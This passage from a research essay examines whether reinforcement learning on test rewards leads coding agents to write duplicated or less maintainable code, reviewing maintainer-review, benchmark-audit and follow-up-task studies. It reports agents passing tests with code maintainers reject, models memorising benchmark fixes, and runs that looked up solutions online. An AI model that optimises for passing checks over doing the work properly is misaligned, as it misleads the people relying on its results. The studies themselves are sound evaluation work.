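Even then, the agent would need abstraction less than a later maintainer would. It wrote the pasted copies recently and may still have them in its context, so it is less likely to miss one. It can also read the whole task at the start, so it only needs to prepare for changes it can foresee. The agent becomes more like a later maintainer once it has to work from a summary of its earlier work.

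These thresholds come from arithmetic with invented success rates. A proper test would train the same model on short and long tasks, then check how often it reuses its own functions and whether doing so helps it pass the tests. Cursor's results for long rollouts cover errors and token use. The search experiment by Zhai and colleagues is the closest parallel, since the gain was clearest when one step depended on an earlier one. However, it involved looking things up rather than writing programs.

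### Other causes of poor code

Language models wrote poor code before current training methods such as GRPO, which was introduced in 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, also summarises earlier work on the faults in that code. In one early study, about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021, had security weaknesses. In another, 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions had problems of style or maintainability.

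Some of these faults probably come from human code. Kadam describes an experiment that put Copilot in situations where human programmers had once introduced a security flaw. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix. Duplication could spread in the same way, but this is an inference from the security result. Orlanski and colleagues also found that agents' code is more verbose than human code in open-source projects, which imitation wouldn't explain.

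It may be impossible to fully separate the effects of human code from those of reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one dataset in pretraining, a different format came to dominate during reinforcement learning, even though the model started with a similar mix of formats as before the change. A bad habit could therefore come from human code but become common only because reinforcement learning amplified it.

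Preference training, which uses a second model's predictions as the reward, may also be to blame. Kadam cites research that found most of the improvement in this reward came from longer answers. A model that has learned to write more could add needless comments, checks and functions, which would fit Karpathy's complaint about exceptions and the oversized patches that Cosine described. GRPO can also encourage long answers, because it divides the penalty for a failed rollout by the rollout's length, so each token in a longer rollout is penalized less. Kadam notes that the studies behind these two explanations didn't look at code quality. A tendency to write more also wouldn't easily explain missing helpers, since writing a helper often takes more tokens than pasting code.

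Agents may also know too little about the project. In the real sessions behind Cursor's benchmark, the median request is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. A request that short is unlikely to mention that the project already has a function for parsing prices, or that a supplier will soon change its format. An agent may write a duplicate because it never found the original. But better instructions wouldn't solve everything. General requests for quality increased the number of static-analysis warnings in Kadam's tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 bypassed `LOG_WARNING` despite its instructions.

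Finally, an agent's first attempt may not be its best, whereas people review and revise much of their code before it enters a project. Kadam had models write 4, 8 or 16 versions of a program and picked one with a ranking based largely on static analysis. On quality measures that the ranking didn't use, the chosen version did at least as well as code produced with planning, self-revision or a reviewing agent in most comparisons. Much of the benefit of those techniques therefore seems to come from the extra attempts. Models can evidently write better code than they produce on a single try, but the reward may still have made good code less frequent. A model that writes clean code in one attempt out of eight might have done so in four out of eight before reinforcement learning.

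Kadam also compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. That would be surprising if reinforcement learning always made code much harder to maintain, because it produces much of the gain in coding ability. But the models also differ in size, pretraining data and rewards, and any of these differences could hide a smaller loss.

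## Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

Maintainers, the programmers responsible for a project, decide whether to merge an agent's patch. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so they also check things that tests don't, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions and whether other programmers will be able to understand it. If agents learn from test rewards to neglect these things, we would expect maintainers to reject many patches that pass the tests.

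In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge agent-written patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

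METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patch much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR made the job a little easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to mind if a patch didn't include its own tests.

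For the main result, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a maintainer would accept a patch that had failed the tests.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

A maintainer may reject a patch that a colleague would have accepted. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes.

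METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of attempts accepted}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 50%. A model whose patches they accepted as often as the human ones would get 100%. The test scores don't need adjusting, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, they therefore accepted roughly 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches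 even after allowing for noise, but these averages imply a figure closer to four in ten.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by the 68% also assumes that reviewers' only mistakes are rejecting good patches. If they sometimes approve bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high. On the other hand, some reviewers may have recognised patches that their project had already merged, which would raise the human rate and make the agents look worse by comparison. None of this is likely to eliminate the gap.

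The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest's gap is larger because the project is more demanding or because its reviewer was.

Evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, though the gap itself was still 20.6 points. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR's data can't establish a steadily widening gap, which would have fitted the idea that more and more training on tests gradually lowers code quality.

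METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length, by estimating how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. Most issues in the benchmark take similar amounts of time, so these estimates involve a lot of extrapolation.

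### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their rejections by main reason. A *core functionality* failure meant that the patch didn't properly fix the issue or had bugs. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something elsewhere in the project. *Code quality* covered patches that worked but had problems such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards.

Only the last of these directly concerns maintainability. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* highlights METR's remark that basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. In those cases the tests had accepted incorrect code that a better test suite might have caught. The 24.2 points therefore overstate how much maintainers objected to style and design. The quality category could also miss some objections, since a patch with both a bug and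 a poor design would normally count under the bug.

The reasons for rejection differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches that passed the tests also did not work properly. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

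The step to Claude Opus 4 does not show that quality declined, because rejections for quality can rise without any code getting worse. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, and 20 of them fail the tests and are also badly written. If its successor writes those 20 patches just as badly but gets them to pass, rejections for quality go up by 20. The improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the view that each new round of training lowers quality. But these models differ in much besides their test rewards, and Anthropic may have rewarded quality directly.

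METR had tried a smaller version of this comparison the year before, in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. It passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems, such as brittle or hard-to-read code. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that the original developers had taken to do the whole job.

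Missing documentation and formatting errors are a nuisance, but they are weak evidence about abstraction. One of METR's published examples is more informative. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while keeping emoji and other compound characters whole. The human version counts such characters with a function the project already had. The agent's version calculates the count from all the boundaries between characters, which it finds with a new helper. It also checks the type of each argument, which the human version doesn't do, and includes a branch for a count of zero that can never run, because the code has just added one to a number that is never negative.

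The agent's code is more abstract if we simply count helpers. This is partly because the agent wrote a new helper that repeats work an existing function could have done, though the helper also returns the positions that the rest of the agent's code needs. A maintainer could reasonably prefer either structure but would still want the dead branch removed.

METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after review. The 47 human patches had already been revised this way, so 68% isn't the acceptance rate for people's first drafts. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. According to The Decoder, co-author Joel Becker added that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. The newest model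 in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

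Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a score in the low eighties may be close to the most that a model could get without cheating.

In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, from the Python code checker pylint, the developers' fix added a helper called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. If an agent solves the problem without a helper of that name, the tests crash before they check anything, so passing depends on guessing how the developers divided up the code.

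The other problem was that models had memorized some of the tasks. The issues and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought nearly impossible to solve from the description alone.

Both findings affect METR's numbers but in opposite directions. If the tests reject good patches more often than METR's small check suggested, then METR counted too many failures as rejections, and the true gap is smaller. If a model has memorized a human fix, it can submit code that a maintainer has already approved, and its patches will look more mergeable than they would on a new issue. The comparison between 40% and 68% covers only patches that passed, so it avoids the first problem but not the second.

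OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict. Others let incomplete fixes pass, which human reviewers named as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

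### A benchmark made from review criteria

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is meant to include a maintainer's judgement in its score. For the first version, released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a rubric that lists the criteria a patch must meet before the developer who wrote the task would merge it.

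Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others run the project's style checks, limit how much the patch may change, or run the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. For readability and design, a language model compares the patch with the maintainer's instructions. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which handles cases like `get_annotation`. So maintainers set the standard, but unlike METR's reviewers they don't look at each patch, and the quality scores depend on how well the model applies their instructions.

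The task writers checked the rubrics by trying to get deliberately bad solutions to pass and good ones to fail. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. They give no score for human contributors, so the results have no human baseline like METR's 68%.

The maintainer marks some criteria as *blockers*, meaning that a patch which misses one can't be merged. The score is

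$$S=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the patch meets every blocker}\\[8pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i*, and $c_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Each model attempts every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, and Cognition reports the average at the model's best level.

Most lost points seem to come from failed blockers. Cognition reported in a post on X that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks and that 57.6% of its attempts met every blocker. Those attempts must therefore have averaged about 93%. That average includes points for the blockers themselves, so it doesn't show that the code was almost perfectly written. The other 42% of attempts weren't necessarily badly designed, since blockers also cover things like correctness, speed and scope.

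In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. A few months later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, which kept those 100 tasks as its main set but, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, gives zero to any run that unfairly looked up a solution online. The revision may explain some of the 20-point rise, but a rise that large in a score that depends on review criteria doesn't suggest that models' code is becoming less mergeable.

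Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, made the test harder again. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. These are the scores that Cognition published with it:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
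| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Every model does worse on the new version because the tasks and rubrics are harder. The two leading models lost about 10 points each and the others lost about 19 to 27, so the gap between first and last grew from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28.

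Cognition has a commercial interest in these rankings because it sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised SWE-2's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, up from 44.2% for the model it was based on. The company also keeps the tasks private, which prevents other laboratories from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Version 2.0 did not help Cognition, though, since SWE-2 dropped from third place among these eight models to sixth.

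### A helper that the model went around

The `LOG_WARNING` task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the new function, also shows how a quality criterion works in practice. The maintainer wanted the function to add the word "warning:" and return the standard error stream, so that a caller can send text through it. With the messages shortened, the required form and the model's version look like this:

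```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The model may have used `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream, because a second call to `LOG_WARNING` would have printed "warning:" again in the middle of the message. It would have been better to chain the lines together in one `LOG_WARNING` call, as in the required form.

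The required form is a blocker, so the model's patch scores zero. The difference isn't visible on the screen, but the task was meant to make one place in the program decide where warnings go, and the model's patch leaves part of that decision in every long warning.

This is the closest that either METR's study or FrontierCode comes to documenting a failure of abstraction. The task gave the model a helper, so the model didn't have to think of one, but it failed to use the helper everywhere it was needed. A count of new functions would miss this failure because it would be the same for both patches. However, this is a single task, which Cognition picked because it illustrates the point well.

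### Where mergeable and abstract come apart

If maintainers rejected far fewer agent patches, that wouldn't show that agents had become better at abstraction, because reviewers also want other things, such as small patches.

In one version of the shop software from earlier, three functions each contain a pasted copy of the parsing rule. A supplier starts writing prices as "$1,200", and someone files an issue saying that refunds crash. An agent could reasonably change only the copy in `refund_due`, make the same change in all three copies, or move the rule into a new function, `parse_price`, and have all three functions call it.

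The first patch fixes what the issue describes and changes one line. Many reviewers would accept it, although the order and tax calculations would still crash on the same price. FrontierCode 2.0 puts more emphasis on catching this. Cognition says its criteria for thoroughness include finding the same bug in neighbouring code when the request mentions only one place. The first patch would fail a rubric like that, but the second would pass, even though it leaves three copies of the same code for the next programmer to find.

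The third patch is the only one that makes the next change easier, but it is also the riskiest in review. FrontierCode's scope criteria can restrict which files a patch touches, how many lines it changes and how many it adds overall. The second patch changes three lines and adds none, while the third changes the same three and adds a function. If the three calculations were in different files and the maintainer had allowed changes only to the refund code, both patches would fail. If the scope limit is a blocker, a patch that fails it scores zero, however good its design.

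A maintainer can reasonably write such a limit, since many projects prefer to receive a reorganisation as a separate patch that reviewers can judge on its own. An agent that tidies up beyond its task also risks damaging unrelated code, and METR's reviewers could reject a patch for that.

Cognition says users expect agents to reuse existing abstractions without being told, so the conflict is mainly about helpers that don't exist yet.

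METR's results are weak evidence about how well agents reuse or create helpers. The human patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for new structure, and its quality category doesn't separate badly chosen names from duplicated functions. The study also didn't follow the code through later changes. If a maintainer had accepted the one-line refund fix, it would have counted as a success even if it made the tax calculation harder to change later.

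## Is agent-written code harder to build on?

A maintainer decides whether to merge a patch before anyone has tried to change the new code. Three groups of researchers have studied the next step by having agents build on existing code. One group had agents extend their own programs through several stages. The other two gave agents the same task on code written by people and on code written by agents.

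### Agents extending their own programs

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark with the code-search tool, has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but not the conversation from earlier stages. The specification describes only the program's commands, inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to divide up the code and has to work with that structure at the next stage. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the Python version, using a prompt that asked only for a program meeting the specification.

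No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the stages. Each stage also includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail.

Agents often add new logic to a function that already exists, which over time can produce a few enormous functions. Structural erosion is meant to capture this. Each function *f* first gets a mass,

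$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

For example, a program might have three functions with complexities of 12, 4 and 3 and lengths of 36, 16 and 16 lines. Their masses are 12 × √36 = 72, 4 × √16 = 16 and 3 × √16 = 12, for a total of 100. Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/100, or 0.72.

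In a program this small, the cutoff means that a small change to the code can change the score a lot. If the agent split the big function into two functions of complexity 6 and 7, erosion would fall to zero, even if nobody could understand one half without reading the other. Erosion would also be zero if the big function had a complexity of 10, and one more branch would raise erosion to about 0.7. In larger programs, a single function affects the score less.

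The second measure is verbosity:

$$\text{verbosity}=\frac{\left|\,\text{lines matching a wasteful pattern}\,\cup\,\text{duplicated lines}\,\right|}{\text{all lines}}$$

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful, duplicated, or both. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 50 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

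Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first stage and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, though the programs also grew. The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from copying, which is the benchmark's most direct evidence about abstraction. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

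One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs illustrates the problem. At the first stage, its main function read the user's command-line options with Python's standard parser. By the eighth stage, the model had replaced the parser with a loop of its own, in which each of seven options had two branches, one for each way of typing the option. In simplified form, one pair looks like this:

```python
if word == "--scope":
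    scope = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--scope="):
    scope = word[len("--scope="):]
    i += 1
```

The other six pairs follow the same pattern, and the model never wrote a helper for them. The function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92. All seven pairs are in this function, so failure to find the original code, which sometimes leads agents to duplicate it, can't be the reason here.

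### The comparison with human projects

To find out whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44, or 2.0 and 2.3 times as high. Only 18 of the human projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

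Human and agent projects differ less clearly in how often their code got worse. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, but 68% of them ended up more verbose than they began, not far below the 75.5% for agents.

Erosion grew by 0.026 per stage in the agents' programs, about five times the median growth between sampled commits in the human projects. These steps aren't equivalent, because a stage adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while sampled commits can be far apart in the history of a much larger one. No people attempted the benchmark's problems, so nobody knows how much their code would erode under the same unexpected requirements.

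The verbosity rules also disadvantage agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. High verbosity is not always a mistake, either. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate file for each model family and these files share much of the same code.

Some of the recent human commits probably contain AI-written code. In the 321 projects with enough commits from before and after January 2024, the median rise in erosion was only 0.014, so that code can't account for much of the gap.

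### What better prompts change

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to improve the agent's code. One lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, needless checks and long chains of conditions. The other is an instruction to plan first, write a simple solution and then refactor it.

In their abstract, Orlanski and colleagues report a reduction of up to a third in initial verbosity and erosion. In the body, they give figures of up to 34.8% for verbosity and up to 62.3% for erosion, so "a third" is right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. On three OpenAI models, the prompt listing things to avoid reduced average verbosity across all stages by 28% to 36% and average erosion by 34% to 58%.

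With the prompts, the programs started out with better code, but it still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Only GPT 5.4, when given the list of things to avoid, finished with better scores than it started with.

With that prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion was 0.21 and GPT 5.4's was 0.28, both below the human average of 0.34. These models can evidently avoid oversized functions when asked, so their usual erosion reflects their default behavior. The result is weaker evidence about good design in general, because the prompt forbids almost exactly what the measure counts.

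Both prompts improved the scores but raised the cost per stage by 12% on average. With the list of things to avoid, GPT 5.5 fully passed 9.2% of the stages, down from 14.8%, though GPT 5.3 Codex passed as many as before. GPT 5.5's drop fits the argument that restructuring code risks failing the tests. Training that rewarded GPT 5.5 only for passing these stages would have favoured the more eroded programs.

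It is less clear that erosion makes the next stage harder. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next stage (−0.02), and using other cutoffs and formulas didn't change this much. Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next stage (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both pass rate (−0.21) and cost (0.50). Agents may cope well with a huge function that a person would find exhausting, or the erosion measure may miss the kinds of bad design that do cause trouble.

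### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* directly measures whether agent-written code is harder to build on. Its framework, CodeThread, takes an issue from an existing benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and removes the bodies of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. A model rewrites the functions from a written description. If the new version passes the tests of existing behaviour and doesn't already solve the issue, the model attempts the issue twice, once on the agent-written version and once on the original human code. Any consistent difference between the two success rates should come from the code the model started with.

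The researchers tested four models on four benchmarks, and in 12 of the 16 combinations the model solved a smaller share of tasks on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 45.2% of the issues on human code and 32.0% on agent code. Some of these rates are based on very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, for instance, is a difference of two tasks out of 16.

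All four models attempted 406 of the tasks under both conditions. Adding up the published results for these gives a steadier picture:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −25 (6.2 points) |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −39 (9.6 points) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −25 (6.2 points) |

The average gap is about 5.5 points, but GPT-5 has no gap. Agent code may not be inherently harder to build on, or GPT-5 may have written better code than the other models. CodeThread doesn't show which explanation is right, because each model worked only on human code and its own.

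The gap was widest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points on average, and narrowest for bug fixes, at 4.1. This is what one would expect if structure were the problem, since refactoring depends on how the existing code is organised more than bug fixing does. However, the refactoring average comes from only 70 tasks.

Each model tried each task only once with the human code and once with the agent code, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical code. Across all the tasks, the two outcomes differed 454 times. The model succeeded only with the human code in about 292 of these cases and only with the agent code in about 162. Luck alone should have produced a roughly even split.

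### Why the follow-up tasks failed

The researchers then looked for features of the code that predict which version wins when the outcomes differ. They measured the agent's first patch with four standard metrics: cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalises nesting, and two measures of size. None of them predicted the result.

The clearest signal in the first patch was a change in how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the agent's code might reject a value the human version accepts, or substitute an empty value for a missing one where the human version would stop with an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human version would otherwise succeed in 60% of the cases where only one version does, such a change would raise that to 73%.

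This resembles Karpathy's complaint that models are terrified of exceptions. An unnecessary check can do harm when a later task needs a value that the check rejects.

But this explains only part of the gap. The researchers had another language model look for the causes of 262 failures on agent code. In 20.6% of them, the changed behaviour was still in the final patch and was directly related to the failing test. In 74.4%, the failure was unrelated to the changed behaviour, and the researchers didn't identify another cause.

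Two features of the method probably bias the comparison in favour of human code. First, OpenAI found that models have memorised some of the fixes in public benchmarks. Those fixes were written for the human version, so they may not fit a function that an agent has rewritten. Second, the filter removes agent versions that already solve the follow-up issue, and some of these may have been unusually general.

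CodeThread also favours the agents because it tests only small design decisions. It keeps the names and inputs of the emptied functions, so a person has already decided how to divide up the program and the agent only fills in the pieces. If the original code has a `parse_price` function, the agent gets an empty version to complete, so an agent that would have pasted the price-parsing rule into three functions never faces that choice.

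### Bad design or broken behaviour?

SWE-Maintain, a benchmark released in October 2026, lets agents make more of these decisions. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* describes 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each with three tasks drawn from real changes in the project's history. Agents attempt the second and third tasks from two starting points, one with the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and one with the agent's own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts.

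Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. All ten combinations of system and model showed a gap, ranging from 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first task, where both starting points were identical, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. When success also required passing the tests of all earlier tasks, agents solved 33.6% of tasks on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own, a gap of 14.0 points.

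The researchers then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests from those in which it didn't:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Gap in solving the new task | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% on developers' code, 19.6% on agents' own |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7%, 1.9% |
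| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3%, 56.6% |

The disadvantage largely vanished when the inherited code passed the earlier tests. The cases with failing tests account for all of the 14.0-point gap and more than 90% of the 5.6-point gap. Part of the 14.0-point gap follows from how success is defined. An agent that inherits code that fails a test has to fix that code to count as successful, but nobody tells it about the failure and it can't see the test.

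The researchers conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mainly broken behaviour, and that agent code which passes the earlier tests is about as good a starting point as the developers' own code. If they are right, more thorough tests during training could prevent most of the harm without rewarding good design.

CodeThread seems to contradict this, because its agent code always passed the existing tests and was still harder to build on. But its clearest signal was altered input checks and error handling, which are changes in behaviour that the tests didn't cover. Code can pass the tests and still behave differently, so some of the gap CodeThread found may be broken behaviour that nobody had tested for.

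The tasks also differ. CodeThread's follow-up tasks depend on functions the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones, which dilutes any effect of design. The models differ too, and the zero for GPT-5 shows how much the choice of model can matter.

The failures labelled "broken behaviour" also include quite different problems. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next attempt started from missing work. In another 26%, the tests failed because of a missing name or a mismatched function signature. Some of these failures may resemble the `get_annotation` case, in which a test required a name the agent could not have guessed. Naming problems don't explain the whole gap in solving the new task, because the gap was still 4.4 points when the inherited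 code ran properly but gave wrong results.

### The evidence for design costs

A case from SWE-Maintain shows how code can pass its tests and still cause problems later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The project's developers solved this by defining a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes from the project's history added new code that used `xrange`. That code worked with the developers' version, but with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed on a task unrelated to Python 3.

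This is the benefit people expect from abstraction, since one definition also covered code written after it. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because whoever wrote the later code knew that the replacement existed and might have written something else in a project without one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, looked for design problems more systematically. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that invites a particular shortcut, and paired ordinary tests with automatic checks on the structure of the code. In 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%), the code passed all the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. Another 36.2% passed both, so roughly a quarter of the attempts that passed the ordinary tests failed the structural check.

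In one task, the agent extends an `add` function to more types of number over three steps. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, although a single generic definition would have covered them all. This is clear evidence that agents duplicate logic when the tests allow it, but weaker evidence that the duplication will cause problems. Four one-line copies are easy to read, and the generic version would also accept unintended types, such as text. Zhu and colleagues also found that success fell from 53.5% on single-step tasks to 20.6% on tasks with several steps, but these rates include ordinary failures to make the code work.

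The split in SWE-Maintain could hide some of the harm from bad design. An agent might solve the first task with tangled code and, because of the tangle, break the first feature while working on the second task. The third task would then start from code that fails an earlier test. SWE-Maintain counts this as broken behaviour, although bad design caused it. This can't happen at the second task, because the agent's only earlier change was to code the developers wrote.

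The cases with passing tests are also easier. On the developers' code, agents passed all tests in 54.3% of these tasks, compared with 23.7% of the others. If design matters most on hard tasks, its effect would be harder to detect in the easier group.

Even within that group, the results don't fully rule out a disadvantage to building on the agent's own code. The researchers removed the tasks that the agent's earlier code had already solved, along with a few that they couldn't evaluate. For solving the new task without breaking anything, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better on the agent's own code, which nearly rules out a disadvantage. But for solving the new task regardless of whether anything else broke, which is closer to what CodeThread measured, the interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better.

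The researchers also found that neither the size nor the complexity of the agent's earlier patch predicted failure on the next task, though they had only 36 failures to analyze. However, simpler code was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded when building on its own code but failed when building on the developers' code.

### Are three tasks enough?

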